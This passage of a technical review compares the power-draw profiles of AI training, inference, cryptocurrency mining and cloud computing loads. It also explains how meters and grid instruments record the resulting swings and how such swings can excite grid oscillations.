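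The shape of the inference power curve depends on the request rate. Wilkins and colleagues recorded ten-minute runs at rates from one request every eight seconds to four requests per second. Under light load, power alternated between idle and active levels. Under moderate load, it moved among many levels in between, and under heavy load it stayed near its maximum except for dips when the queue emptied. They needed 8 to 12 power levels to describe most of these curves. Power varied more within each level for mixture-of-experts models, because the text determines which parts of the network they use.

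Over a day, inference power depends mainly on how many people are using the service. Microsoft's POLCA study (Patel and colleagues, 2023), the source of the figures given earlier, was an early attempt to measure the spare power this leaves in a fleet. It concluded that operators could add about 30% more capacity to inference clusters. More recent work has used measured server power to simulate whole sites.

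Wilkins and colleagues simulated 240 servers, each with eight A100s, using a day of request data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their model turns the request times into a sequence of power levels for each server and adds 1 kW for the server's other components. It then adds up the power of all the servers and multiplies the total by a PUE of 1.3. In tests on single servers, its median energy error was below 5% for ordinary language models and about 11% for mixture-of-experts models. The simulated site averaged 0.63 MW and peaked at 0.75 MW during an afternoon surge. Its fastest ramp was 0.11 MW in 15 minutes.

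Adding many servers together also smoothed power in the simulation, with the standard deviation falling from 58% of the average for one server to 13% for the site. If the servers had varied independently, the site's figure would have been about 4% (58% ÷ √240). Most of the remaining variation probably comes from the daily rise and fall in demand, which all the servers share. AI agents could weaken the smoothing, because one finished request may trigger several others at once.

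Vercellino and colleagues also used Azure request patterns to simulate a year of demand at a 1 MW inference site. Demand rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. With an average of 40% of its servers in use, the site averaged 0.39 MW and peaked at 0.80 MW. At 80% use, the average rose to 0.66 MW but the peak stayed the same, so the daily pattern was much flatter. The simulated night-time demand may be too low, because the researchers assumed that an unused server draws 420 W, about what they measured with no program loaded. A server that keeps its model in memory overnight would draw more.

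### Cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin mining machines guess at a numerical puzzle by computing huge numbers of hashes. Each hash is independent of the others, so the machines don't have to combine results at regular intervals. A mining site should therefore draw nearly constant power for as long as its owner runs it, whether measured over a second or several hours. This is an inference from how the machines work. The Texas grid measurements below cover slower changes in load and the response to grid disturbances.

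Electricity is a miner's main running cost, and the decision to keep mining depends on a simple comparison:

break-even electricity price = mining revenue ÷ electricity used to earn it

Miners measure revenue by the hashprice, the amount that a given computing speed earns per day. Suppose the hashprice is $50 a day for a petahash per second (10¹⁵ guesses a second), and newer machines with that total speed draw 20 kW. They use 480 kWh a day, so they lose money and should stop when electricity costs more than about $104 per megawatt-hour. Older machines that draw 30 kW at the same speed have a limit of about $69, so they should stop first as the price rises. Both limits double if the hashprice doubles.

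*Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (2026) found this behavior in Texas. Above a threshold price, total mining load fell as electricity became more expensive, and it fell less when the hashprice was high. The study did not observe individual machines, but the combined load behaved like a mixture of machines with different break-even prices. Miners also responded to transmission charges that depend on how much a customer draws when demand on the whole grid peaks, since switching off at those times can save them money even if mining would otherwise be profitable.

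Large cryptocurrency miners in Texas tend to change their load in blocks. *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets* (2024) cites an observation by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, that the consumption of mining firms with a capacity of at least 75 MW responded to price between settlement intervals but not within them. A settlement interval is the short period for which the market calculates payments. The firms also made large cuts in summer months when the grid was under stress. The load curve of such a site would show flat stretches separated by steep steps.

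Miners can also earn money by agreeing to switch off in an emergency. *Modeling and Analysis of Utilizing Cryptocurrency Mining for Demand Flexibility* (2022) describes a reserve service in which relays disconnect a load automatically when grid frequency falls too low, or the operator interrupts it with ten minutes' notice. During the Texas power crisis of February 2021, customers of all kinds providing this service cut their demand by more than 1,400 MW.

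Other drops are unplanned. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that ERCOT has analyzed 32 events since January 2023 in which voltage disturbances caused large electronic loads to fall by 100 MW or more. Cryptocurrency mining was involved in 28 of them, and none involved conventional data centers. Mughees and colleagues report that facilities lost between 17% and 95% of their load in 26 of these events up to September 2025.

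Data centers can also drop load suddenly, so a sudden drop alone does not identify a cryptocurrency mine. In July 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia moved about 3,800 MW of load to backup supplies after a single transmission fault. Price data can help distinguish a planned mining cut from a response to a fault, because the planned cut should coincide with expensive power or a peak in grid demand.

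### Ordinary cloud computing

A conventional cloud data center runs websites, databases, business software and many other programs for unrelated customers. Fluctuations in the programs' power draw cancel, as they do for chips with unrelated timing. A million independent tasks, each drawing 50 W on average with a standard deviation of 50 W, would together draw an average of 50 MW with a standard deviation of 50 kW, or 0.1% of the average.

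According to *EasyRider*, the software that assigns work to servers, such as Kubernetes or Google's Borg, smooths the load further by staggering job starts over several seconds. Bashir and colleagues note that such sites usually drew less than 100 MW before the growth of AI.

Real cloud tasks are partly correlated, because they follow the same daily rhythm and a popular event can raise demand for many services at once. The Google chart described earlier shows fluctuations of about 1.5 MW in a cloud data center, far more than the 50 kW in the idealized example.

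Over a day, cloud computing and online inference can have similar power profiles because both follow user activity. The differences are clearer at a single server, where a GPU running a language model can move between idle and nearly full power within a second.

### Batch inference and separate prefill pools

When nobody is waiting for an answer, an operator can submit inference requests in large batches, for example to classify millions of documents or write training data. Vercellino and colleagues tested this on one server with Llama-3 70B. Power rose very quickly, then stayed level or declined until the batch finished, after 10 to 85 seconds. Power increased with batch size up to about 325 prompts, where the server reached 2.8 kW. Doubling the maximum answer length roughly doubled the running time.

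If an operator ran equal batches one after another, power would dip at regular intervals. A ten-second batch would repeat at 0.1 Hz, close to the 0.09 Hz estimated earlier for Meta's training run on 8,192 GPUs. But the cycle would appear across a whole site only if the servers started their batches together. Batch inference has no gradient exchange to keep servers aligned, so if each took a new batch when ready, they would soon drift out of sync.

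Some scientific programs have regular cycles too. Jain and colleagues measured the power of an MI300X GPU running LSMS, a program that calculates the properties of materials. Each iteration lasted tens of seconds, and only one step of it ran on the GPU. The GPU therefore spent most of its time near its idle power of about 170 W and jumped above its TDP in short bursts.

Language-model services can also divide prefill and decode between separate pools of GPUs, as Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) note in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. Based on Wilkins and colleagues' percentages, a busy prefill pool of H100s would draw about 600 W per GPU and a decode pool about 350 W. The prefill pool would resemble the computing phase of a training job, without the regular drops between iterations. Power draw in both pools would still follow the daily pattern of requests.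 These levels are estimates, and operators can change each pool's power draw by setting its clock speed separately.

### Fine-tuning and small training jobs

Fine-tuning uses the same kind of iteration as training from scratch, but the jobs are usually smaller and shorter. Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 2 to 16 servers, each with four H100s. Average running time fell from 86 minutes on 2 servers to 30 minutes on 16. After start-up, power fluctuated rapidly, with occasional low stretches. The GPUs paused to communicate with one another and to move data to and from the CPUs. Training also stopped every 48 iterations to evaluate the model.

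The standard deviation of total power grew in direct proportion to the number of servers, as expected if they ran in lockstep. Going from 2 to 16 servers would therefore raise it about eightfold, compared with 2.8-fold if the servers varied independently. The standard deviation covers the whole session, including the start-up period, so it does not reflect the iterations alone.

Evaluating a model during a training run can cause larger power swings than the training. In the same study, the power of 16 servers training Stable Diffusion, an image generator, moved between about 12 and 48 kW. The widest swings came during evaluation, when the model ran inference to produce images.

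Other fine-tuning jobs draw less power. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured 272 to 361 W per H100 during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. That is 39 to 52% of TDP, about what a GPU draws during decode.

A daily cycle in power use is not enough to show that a facility is doing inference. A site with many small jobs can have one too, because people submit the jobs. Vercellino and colleagues used job records from Shanghai AI Lab to simulate a 10 MW facility running a mix of fine-tuning and small training jobs. Submissions increased after 8 a.m., and power peaked after 4 p.m. The pattern was clearest when, on average, 40 to 60% of the servers were in use.

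Some training may have no visible short cycle. Newkirk and colleagues found the characteristic power fluctuations when training transformers, the type of network behind language models, but power draw was steady for small convolutional networks, an older type used to process images. Their instruments measured power every two seconds at one site and every five minutes at the other, so they could have missed a faster cycle.

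### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method after initial training to improve the model's reasoning. Each round contains a long stretch of inference followed by a shorter stretch of training.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues timed these stages in *RollPacker* (2025), using 32 NVIDIA H800s and a 14-billion-parameter model. Generating answers took 66 to 72% of each round, scoring them 5 to 13%, and training 21 to 23%. Three quarters of the answers were no longer than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. GPU utilization began near 80%, then fell to zero on each GPU as it finished its answers and waited for the longest one to be completed. They measured utilization, not power, but power would presumably fall in the same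 uneven steps.

These rounds are much longer than ordinary training iterations. At 50 tokens a second, a 16,000-token answer takes 320 seconds. If generation takes 70% of the round, the round lasts about seven and a half minutes, including about 100 seconds of training near the end. The faster cycle of ordinary training could appear only during those 100 seconds. The longer cycle would be irregular because the length of the longest answer varies from round to round.

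The shape of the curve also depends on how the operator divides the GPUs. Sharma and colleagues compare three arrangements:

- **Shared GPUs:** the same chips alternate between generation and training, so the whole job changes from one kind of load to the other.
- **Separate pools that take turns:** one pool waits while the other works. Total power can change greatly if the pools differ in size.
- **Separate pools that overlap:** generation continues while training uses answers produced earlier, which removes much of the alternation.

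One of the tested layouts had 8 GPUs for generation and 32 for training. As a rough illustration, if a working GPU draws 600 W and a waiting one 140 W, the job would draw 9.3 kW during generation and 20.3 kW during training when the pools take turns. With 20 GPUs in each pool, it would draw 14.8 kW in both stages and the swing would disappear. Sharma and colleagues' power-saving controller reduces the clock speed of waiting GPUs, which saves energy but can deepen the low points of an uneven layout.

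Even when the stages overlap, one pool of GPUs can be idle most of the time. Morrison and colleagues used this arrangement to train Olmo 3, a family of openly documented language models. The GPUs that generated answers drew an estimated 600 W each, while those that trained the model averaged 130 to 220 W because they were idle about 75% of the time. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generating answers accounted for 87% of the energy used in the final stages of training. Most of the load curve of such a training job would therefore look like inference.

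### The loads compared

In the table, M marks a measurement, S a simulation and R reasoning from how the load works. Measurements from one server or one job may not hold for a whole site.

| Load | Mean level | Short-term variation | Regularity | Daily pattern | Sudden drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training job | High; up to 76% of server rating (M) | Large and in lockstep (M) | Strong, often near 1 Hz or slower (M) | Very weak (R) | Checkpoints, failures and the end of a run (M) |
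| Online inference | Follows demand; up to 80% of GPU and CPU rating (M) | Large on one server (M), much smaller across a site (S) | No fixed cycle (M) | Strong (S) | Brief dips on one server (M) |
| Batch inference | Up to 80% of GPU and CPU rating (M) | Fast rise, then level or declining (M) | Regular if equal batches repeat (R) | Depends on the operator's schedule (R) | At the end of each batch (M) |
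| Cryptocurrency mining | Near full power while running (R) | Very small (R) | No short cycle (R) | Cuts when power is expensive or grid demand peaks (M) | Common in voltage disturbances, 17–95% of load (M) |
| Ordinary cloud computing | Follows demand (R) | Small; about 1.5 MW in one example (M) | No short cycle (R) | Smooth rise and fall (R) | None in ERCOT's 32 events (M) |
| Fine-tuning | 39–52% of GPU TDP in one case (M) | Grows in proportion to server count (M) | Repeated iterations with longer pauses (M) | Can follow working hours (S) | Evaluation (M) and the end of each job (R) |
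| Reinforcement learning | About 600 W per generating GPU (R), 130–220 W per training GPU (M) | Depends on how the GPUs are divided (R) | Rounds of minutes, with varying length (R) | Weak (R) | When GPUs wait for the longest answers (R) |

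## What a meter can and cannot record

The load curves compared so far were measured at points ranging from a single GPU to a grid connection. Some instruments took 50 readings a second and others took one every few minutes. The equipment between the chip and the meter can change the recorded size and shape of a power swing, as can the meter's own processing. At one cycle per second, the equipment usually changes the swing very little, but an unsuitable meter can remove it from the record completely.

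### What each stage of the power path removes

A server's power supply converts alternating current to direct current, and its capacitors store a little energy. These supplies limit a facility's fastest ramps to roughly 50 milliseconds. This barely affects a 1 Hz cycle but removes a GPU's microsecond changes, and a linear 50-millisecond ramp would also remove a 20 Hz cycle.

Slow cycles reach the meter because the capacitors hold too little energy to flatten them. During computation, the example job draws 10.5 MW more than its 89.5 MW average for 0.65 seconds, so the capacitors would have to supply 6.8 MJ in every cycle. Capacitors that could carry the full 100 MW load for two grid cycles (33 milliseconds) would hold only 3.3 MJ.

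The UPS comes next. In the common double-conversion type, one converter turns the grid's alternating current into direct current and another turns it back for the servers, with a battery connected between them. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) models how a change in computing load passes through such converters. The direct-current voltage changes first, then a control loop changes the target for the grid current, and a faster loop adjusts the current itself. These steps take time, but a load swing that repeats about once a second should still reach the grid unless the operator uses the battery to smooth it.

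Many UPS units also have an economy mode, in which grid power goes straight to the servers and the UPS takes over within milliseconds of a voltage dip. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* points out that a facility can switch between the two modes, so a measurement made in one mode does not describe the other.

Transformers, which change the voltage, store almost no energy from one moment to the next, so they pass a slow power swing nearly unchanged.

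Kimpson and colleagues assume that the whole path to the meter leaves the signal unchanged, which is reasonable for slow cycles. They also model an exception, where the facility's electrical network suppresses a narrow band of frequencies. If a job cycled at a frequency inside that band, its spectral line would weaken while the rest of the spectrum stayed the same.

Other loads at the site have a larger effect than any of this equipment. If the example job shares a site with 200 MW of inference, its swing at the grid connection is still 30 MW, but that is 10% of the peak load instead of 30%. The inference also adds its own fluctuations.

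### Where to put the meter

On-chip sensors and software that logs chip activity can link power use to a particular job. They miss the power used by the CPUs and fans and the losses in the power supplies. They also don't show how the UPS and other protective equipment respond when grid voltage drops.

A rack meter measures whole servers but can still separate jobs that run on different racks. Covering a site rack by rack takes many meters, about 1,400 for the example job at 72 accelerators per rack. A meter on the main switchboard, which distributes power within the building, combines the load of many racks. During a fault, a switchboard meter downstream of the UPS shows the servers continuing to run on battery power, while one upstream shows their load disappearing.

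A utility can usually read only the meter at the point of interconnection. That meter records the site's total power, so an analyst has to infer which jobs and machines contributed to it.

### Sampling and aliasing

A digital meter takes readings at intervals, and its sampling rate is the number of readings per second. Representing a cycle takes more than two readings per cycle, so the highest frequency a record can represent is half the sampling rate. Engineers call this the Nyquist limit. A faster cycle appears in the record at a false, lower frequency, an effect known as aliasing:

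f_alias = |f_true − n × f_s|

Here f_s is the sampling rate and n is the whole number that brings the result below the Nyquist limit.

Utility control rooms monitor substations through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems. Dominion's records a reading about every four seconds, according to *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis* (Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues, 2026). This is a sampling rate of 0.25 Hz, which gives a Nyquist limit of 0.125 Hz. If the example job ran at exactly 1 Hz, every reading would fall at the same point in the cycle, and the record would be flat at either 100 or 70 MW. If the job sped up by 1%, the record would show one cycle every 100 seconds (0.01 Hz), which an engineer could easily mistake for cooling equipment switching on and off.

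Sampling at exactly twice the cadence is not enough either. With two instantaneous readings a second, there is a 30% chance that both fall within the example job's 0.65-second computing phase. The record would then show a constant 100 MW until the cadence drifted.

### Averaging

Many meters report average power over an interval instead of an instantaneous value. Averaging suppresses fast cycles that would otherwise cause aliasing, but it also shrinks the cycle of interest. To find out by how much, average a wave of frequency f over a window of τ seconds centered on its peak:

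(1 ÷ τ) × ∫ cos(2πft) dt, from t = −τ/2 to τ/2, = sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)

The share of the wave's amplitude that remains is therefore |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|.

The 1 Hz component of the example job's power has an amplitude of 17 MW. A 0.1-second average leaves 98% of that amplitude. A 0.5-second average leaves 64%, or 10.8 MW, and removes the 2 Hz and 4 Hz components, so the square wave looks almost smooth. A 1-second average removes the cycle completely, because every window contains 0.65 seconds at 100 MW and 0.35 seconds at 70 MW, wherever it starts. The cancellation is exact only when the window matches the cycle. If the job cycled at 0.9 Hz, a 1-second average would leave 11% of the amplitude, or about 1.9 MW.

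Someone who knows the averaging window can correct for it by dividing the measured amplitude by the share that remains after averaging. The correction magnifies the meter's noise, and it fails where the share is zero. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed requires at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

Billing data are far too slow to record the example job's power swings. Averaging over a period τ leaves at most 1 ÷ (πfτ) of a swing with frequency f. For the example job, that is about 0.1%, or 18 kW, after five minutes and at most 6 kW after 15 minutes. A meter accurate to 0.1% could be wrong by 90 kW at this load, so what remains of the swing would be too small to distinguish from meter error. Five-minute data also cannot represent any cycle shorter than ten minutes. The example job would produce the same bill as a factory with a constant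 load of 89.5 MW.

Longer events show up in meter readings. If a checkpoint cut an otherwise steady load by 80 MW for 30 seconds, the five-minute average would fall by 8 MW.

Slow data can also show the broad type of customer. Ghosh and colleagues took SCADA readings from 46 transformers in Northern Virginia, converted them to hourly averages because their timestamps did not line up, and grouped the transformers by the shape and range of their daily load. One group had a typical daily range about four to five times those of the others, and its load followed the temperature closely, so they inferred that it served homes and businesses. They attributed the flatter groups to different kinds of data centers but could not classify these precisely, because one transformer may supply several facilities as well as homes. They analyzed only two summer days, plus a check in winter, and did not try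 to separate training from inference.

### Synchrophasors and waveform recorders

Faster instruments measure the voltage and current waveforms. A waveform recorder stores thousands of readings a second. A phasor measurement unit takes similar readings but uses them to estimate the size and timing of the grid's 60 Hz wave. It reports this estimate, called a synchrophasor, usually 30 or 60 times a second.

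That estimate requires a filter that keeps frequencies close to 60 Hz and suppresses the rest. A 10 Hz power swing adds components to the waveform at 50 and 70 Hz, which the filter weakens. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) found in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* that a standard filter removes nearly 40% of a 10 Hz oscillation at 30 reports a second and about 10% at 60. In a simulation at 60 reports a second, a 20 Hz oscillation lost about 80% of its size. A commercial unit they tested preserved a 5 Hz oscillation but removed between 72% and nearly all of a 27 Hz one, depending on the filter setting.

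The international standard for these units guarantees accuracy only up to 2 Hz for the faster-responding class and 5 Hz for the other. A higher reporting rate does not extend the guarantee beyond these limits. Manufacturers usually keep the filter's design secret, so engineers would have to measure its response in a laboratory before they could correct for it as they would for averaging.

An event in Texas shows both kinds of error together. In October 2024 a large cryptocurrency mining load began to oscillate. Synchrophasors reported 30 times a second indicated a swing of 25 MW at about 7.5 Hz, while a waveform recorder at the same place showed 50 MW at about 23 Hz. Aliasing explains the wrong frequency, since |23 − 30| = 7, and filtering explains most of the missing power. (Chatterjee and colleagues associate oscillations like this one with power electronics, so it does not contradict the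 steady computing load expected of miners.)

| Instrument | Readings | Highest frequency it can represent | The example job's 1 Hz cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One average every 5–15 minutes | 0.0006–0.0017 Hz | Flat at 89.5 MW |
| SCADA | One every 1–5 seconds | 0.1–0.5 Hz | Flat, or a false slower cycle |
| Synchrophasor | 30 or 60 a second | 15 or 30 Hz, with accuracy guaranteed to 2 or 5 Hz | Correct size and frequency, with rounded edges |
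| Waveform recorder | Thousands a second | Over 1,000 Hz | Complete |

Synchrophasors are good enough to capture the cadence of a large training job. Faster fluctuations within the computing phase require a waveform recorder, but most of these record only when triggered by a disturbance, and a job's ordinary cycle may not trigger them. Continuous recording produces very large amounts of data, so Chatterjee and colleagues suggest, as one option, analyzing the waveform at the substation and sending only a summary to the control room.

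### Dominion's 0.40 Hz cycle

The most detailed public grid-side account of such a cycle comes from Dominion. In July 2025 a transmission line went out of service in a part of its Virginia network with many data centers. Power on a neighboring line then appeared to start swinging by 10 to 15 MW, which set off intermittent overload alarms. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) showed in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* that a data center was causing the swings. Because the swings followed the outage, they had looked like instability, in which the grid and its control equipment sustain an oscillation of their own.

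Their recorders took 4,800 readings a second at four substations and produced synchrophasors, which the researchers analyzed at 30 a second. The investigation proceeded in several steps:

1. They compared the line's power spectrum before and after the outage and found new peaks at 0.40 Hz and its multiples.
2. They compared active power, which does useful work, with reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment. Oscillations on Dominion's system often involve voltage control and reactive power, but this one was mostly in active power.
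3. They measured how strongly each line and load took part at 0.40 Hz and its multiples. One of two supply points for a data center rated at 100 MW stood out. The other showed nothing, because the facility's load had temporarily moved to the first.
4. They checked how voltage and power changed relative to each other, and concluded that the data center was driving the oscillation.
5. They examined a full 24 hours of data. The data center had been cycling before the outage, and its pattern did not change when the line went out.

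The cycle had paused just before the outage, so a short before-and-after comparison made it seem new. The outage had also sent the data center's supply through a single line, where the swing was much easier to see. The researchers warn that automatic alarms based on the total energy of an oscillation would probably have reported instability too.

The alarms were intermittent because of the SCADA sampling rate. A 0.40 Hz cycle lasts 2.5 seconds. With a reading every four seconds, it would appear as a 0.1 Hz cycle lasting ten seconds, and only some readings would land near a peak.

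Mishra and colleagues then extended the analysis back to June 2024, when the supply point entered service. A year at 30 readings a second is about 950 million readings for each quantity, so they used a stored lower-resolution version that still covered frequencies below 1 Hz. The cycle had a base frequency of 0.7 Hz from mid-June to early September 2024 and never returned to it. The most common frequency over the year was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.40 Hz cycle appeared only after nearly a year. Each pattern lasted at least several days. The 0.2 Hz peaks drifted continuously in December 2024 but stayed in place in 2025.

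These frequencies fit large training jobs, and a change of batch size or model could explain the shifts between them. But the paper does not identify the workload, so the record establishes that the facility's load was cyclic but not why. A short baseline would also have been misleading, because an engineer who had studied only the summer of 2024 would have expected a 0.7 Hz cycle that the site never produced again.

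### Why a load fell

Even a perfect recorder at the point of interconnection may not show why a load changed. If a facility's load falls by 20% during a voltage dip, either its computing has slowed or a fifth of its equipment has switched to battery power and kept running. Grid operators need to know which happened, because only the switch to battery power is a failure to stay connected during a disturbance.

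Albustami and colleagues show that a loss of connected equipment and a drop in computing demand can produce identical meter readings. They write the grid current as i = η × G(v, u), where η is the share of equipment still connected, v is the voltage and u is the computing demand. If current is proportional to demand, 80% of the equipment at full demand (η = 0.8) draws the same current as all of it at 80% demand (η = 1). The voltage is also the same, because the current and the grid determine it.

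The proof applies once fast electrical changes have settled. Before then, protective equipment can cut current faster than a workload change can pass through the power supplies. At frequencies up to about 20 Hz, a cut completed in 16 milliseconds resembles an instantaneous step. For a 50-millisecond cut, that limit falls to about 6 Hz. If d is the size of the part of the signal that no workload change could imitate, measured in units of meter noise, an ideal test picks the wrong cause with probability Q(d/2), where Q is the upper tail of the normal distribution. Keeping errors below 5% requires a d of about 3.3.

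This ideal test depends on an almost perfect model of the facility. In a simulation where three of a site's ten groups of equipment disconnected, the best-matching workload change reproduced the grid current to within 3% of the current lost. The researchers' predictions of facility current were off by as much as 22%, far too much to detect so small a difference.

The method therefore also uses data on computing demand. From these data and the grid voltage, it predicts the current the facility would draw with everything connected, and compares it with the measured current. Suppose the example job's load falls from 100 to 56 MW during a fault, and its workload data show that the chips have just begun to communicate. With everything connected, the facility would then draw 70 MW, so 80% of it (56 ÷ 70) is still connected. The ordinary end of an iteration accounts for 30 MW of the drop, and disconnection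 for the other 14 MW.

Albustami and colleagues tested this on simulated disturbances at two data centers and a cryptocurrency mine. With grid-side data alone, the method reported a disconnection in 47 to 86% of cases where nothing had disconnected. With workload data, it made no such error during the disturbance and one after voltage had recovered. These results exclude cases where conditions fell outside the method's calibration, for which it produces no result. When the researchers reduced the grid data to 60 readings a second, the method again reported false disconnections during the disturbance, in about half of the cases where nothing had disconnected.

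Workload data can come from power measured at the output of the UPS, because the servers continue to draw power from the battery when equipment disconnects. Measurements taken where electricity enters the facility are useless for this purpose, since they fall at every disconnection whether or not the workload has changed.

Grid-side data may be enough to distinguish a disconnection from a fall in computing demand when everything disconnects at once. In the simulated data centers, the converters' input filters stayed energized after a full disconnection, and more than 99% of the remaining current was reactive, compared with 28 to 45% after a fall in computing demand. Partial disconnections did not produce such a clear difference.

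### How little facility data is public

Few of these methods have been tested on real data from a whole facility. Albustami and colleagues used only simulations, as did Kimpson and colleagues. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reviewed 160 documents and found evidence for 33 combinations of model type and electrical behavior, but for 25 of them the evidence included no electrical measurement. It found no case in which researchers had finalized a model of a particular data center and then successfully tested it against a separate measured disturbance.

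At a webinar in March 2026, an engineer asked whether a strong body of real training waveforms existed. Other attendees replied that very few public records came from actual facilities instead of test rigs, according to the questions and answers published by NASPI (2026), a North American synchrophasor initiative. One pointed to MIT's Supercloud dataset, which has labeled records of GPU power for training and inference. Those labels apply to single chips, while Dominion's year of grid-side data has no published labels.

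## What the swings do to the grid, and the limits grid bodies have set

The effect of a power swing on the grid depends on its frequency as well as its size. A grid has natural frequencies, and a load that cycles steadily near one of them can cause an oscillation much larger than the load's own swing. Engineers call this a forced oscillation because an outside source drives it and it dies away once the source stops.

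### Resonance

Most large power plants generate electricity with heavy rotors that turn in step. If load rises near one group of generators, their rotors slow slightly and fall behind the rest. Power then flows toward them from elsewhere and pulls them back into step, but their momentum carries them too far and they swing back. Generators joined by power lines behave like weights joined by springs. Each pattern of swinging, called a mode, has a natural frequency, and damping makes the swinging fade.

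For a single mode, the motion follows the equation of a damped oscillator with an outside push:

x″ + 2ζωx′ + ω²x = ω²X₀ sin(2πft)

Here x is how far one group of generators has moved ahead of the other, ω is 2π times the mode's natural frequency fₙ, and ζ is the damping ratio. The right-hand side represents a load that cycles at frequency f. X₀ is the displacement that the same change in load would cause if it happened very slowly. The oscillation settles at an amplitude of X₀ × M, where

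M = 1 ÷ √[(1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²], with r = f ÷ fₙ

When the load cycles exactly at the natural frequency, the first and third terms on the left of the equation of motion cancel, so only damping opposes the push. M then reaches 1 ÷ (2ζ), which is 5 for a well-damped mode (ζ = 10%) and 16.7 for a lightly damped one (ζ = 3%).

With 3% damping, the oscillation builds to 63% of its final size in about five cycles. That is only seconds for most modes and a negligible part of a training run.

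A job can cause resonance without matching the natural frequency exactly, because the response stays above 70% of its peak over a band about 2ζfₙ wide. For a mode at 0.6 Hz with 3% damping, the band is about 0.04 Hz wide, so the job's cadence has to be within about 3% of the natural frequency. Meta's training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, which would not be enough to take a well-matched job out of resonance.

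### Three frequency ranges

Generators in one region swing against those in another at frequencies below about 1 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.7 Hz for these inter-area modes and cites measured values of 0.16 to 0.32 Hz for the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America. Large training jobs can cycle at these frequencies. The estimated cadence of Meta's run on 16,384 GPUs was 0.16 Hz, and the most common frequency in Dominion's year of records was 0.2 Hz.

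One plant or a few neighboring generators swing against the rest of the grid at about 1 to 2.5 Hz. The example job's 1 and 2 Hz components both fall in this range.

From about 7 Hz upward, the concern is damage to turbine shafts. A large steam turbine and its generator form a row of heavy rotors on one long shaft, which twists slightly when the electrical load changes. The shaft has very little damping, so a small power swing at one of its natural frequencies can make it twist strongly, and fatigue from repeated twisting can crack the metal. Training causes power swings in this range at higher multiples of its cadence and through faster fluctuations within the computing phase. *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, ERCOT, 2026) reports that this kind of problem has already occurred in the field. In January 2026,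 ERCOT was still developing a method to quantify the effect on generators.

In January 2019, a steam turbine in Florida produced a power oscillation of about 200 MW at 0.25 Hz, within the frequency range of the Eastern Interconnection's inter-area modes. The oscillation lasted 18 minutes and still measured 50 MW in New England. The example job's 30 MW swing is less than a sixth as large as the turbine's, but a 1 GW job with the same proportions would swing by 300 MW.

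### The example job on a test grid

The resonance criterion applies the oscillator equation to a standard model of the New England grid, with ten generators and 6.1 GW of load. One generator represents the whole New York system, and New England and New York swing against each other at about 0.6 Hz. The paper calculates how large a training cluster can be before it moves the grid's frequency more than 0.05 Hz from its normal 60 Hz. That threshold is slightly below a trigger limit used in the Eastern Interconnection.

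For a cluster of 100,000 H100s that compute for 80% of each iteration, the grid's frequency deviation depends on how long each iteration takes. With an iteration every 1.67 seconds (0.6 Hz) and 3% damping, the deviation passes the limit within ten seconds and settles at 0.075 Hz. The power flowing between the regions oscillates with an amplitude of 266 MW, although the cluster's own power swings by only 66.7 MW. With an iteration every 2.5 seconds, the deviation is 0.010 Hz. The largest safe cluster at resonance is 66,900 GPUs with 3% damping and 222,900 with 10%.

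For the example job at its normal cadence of 1 Hz, the same formulas give an M of 0.56 and a frequency deviation of about 0.003 Hz. If the job ran at 0.6 Hz with the same power levels and 3% damping, its 17 MW component would cause a deviation of 0.051 Hz, just over the limit, and an oscillation of about 180 MW between the regions. At 0.3 Hz, the component at twice the cadence would match the mode's frequency and cause a deviation of 0.023 Hz, which a check of the cadence alone would miss.

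Real inter-area modes in the Eastern Interconnection are slower than 0.6 Hz, and the paper concludes that they would reduce the safe cluster size by about a factor of three. That estimate assumes the rotating mass of the New England model. The whole interconnection has many times as much and is harder to move, so the reduction does not carry over directly. Damping also depends on which plants are running, so a cadence that is harmless one day may be less so on another.

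### What larger simulations found

Ko and Zhu tested their load model on a simulated version of the western North American grid with 179 buses (junctions where lines, plants and loads connect) and 60.8 GW of load. They added seven 1 GW data centers, each with a fifth of its load fluctuating and the rest constant. With their average drop of 30%, the main job at each site would swing by about 54 MW, and all seven together would swing by at most 380 MW, or 0.6% of the grid's load.

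Grid frequency nevertheless oscillated by about 0.2 Hz from peak to trough at the worst-affected generator. When the researchers halved the generators' inertia (their resistance to changes in speed), the oscillation grew to more than 0.4 Hz. Replacing seven of the generators with renewable plants lowered the grid's total inertia even further, but the oscillation was smaller than in the original case. The replacement had removed a natural oscillation of the grid at 1.06 Hz, close to the main frequency of the data centers' power swings, and removing that match had more effect than lowering the inertia.

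Spreading the data centers out made the oscillations larger, because it put more of them near buses where they could excite a mode. The researchers had expected the oscillations to be worst when the data centers were all close together. But in one run with the data centers clustered, the voltage at a bus fell to 84% of its normal level and the simulation failed.

They also simulated a 140-bus model of part of the eastern grid, with 27.7 GW of load and three 1 GW data centers. It had no problematic modes near 1 Hz, and the largest oscillation was about 0.1 Hz. Reducing the data centers' swings by 50 to 90% lowered the oscillation far more than increasing the damping of the generators by 20 to 80%.

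The absolute sizes of these oscillations may be unreliable because both grid models contained unstable modes, which grow without any outside push. Operators would not knowingly run a real grid in that condition. The comparisons between cases are probably more reliable.

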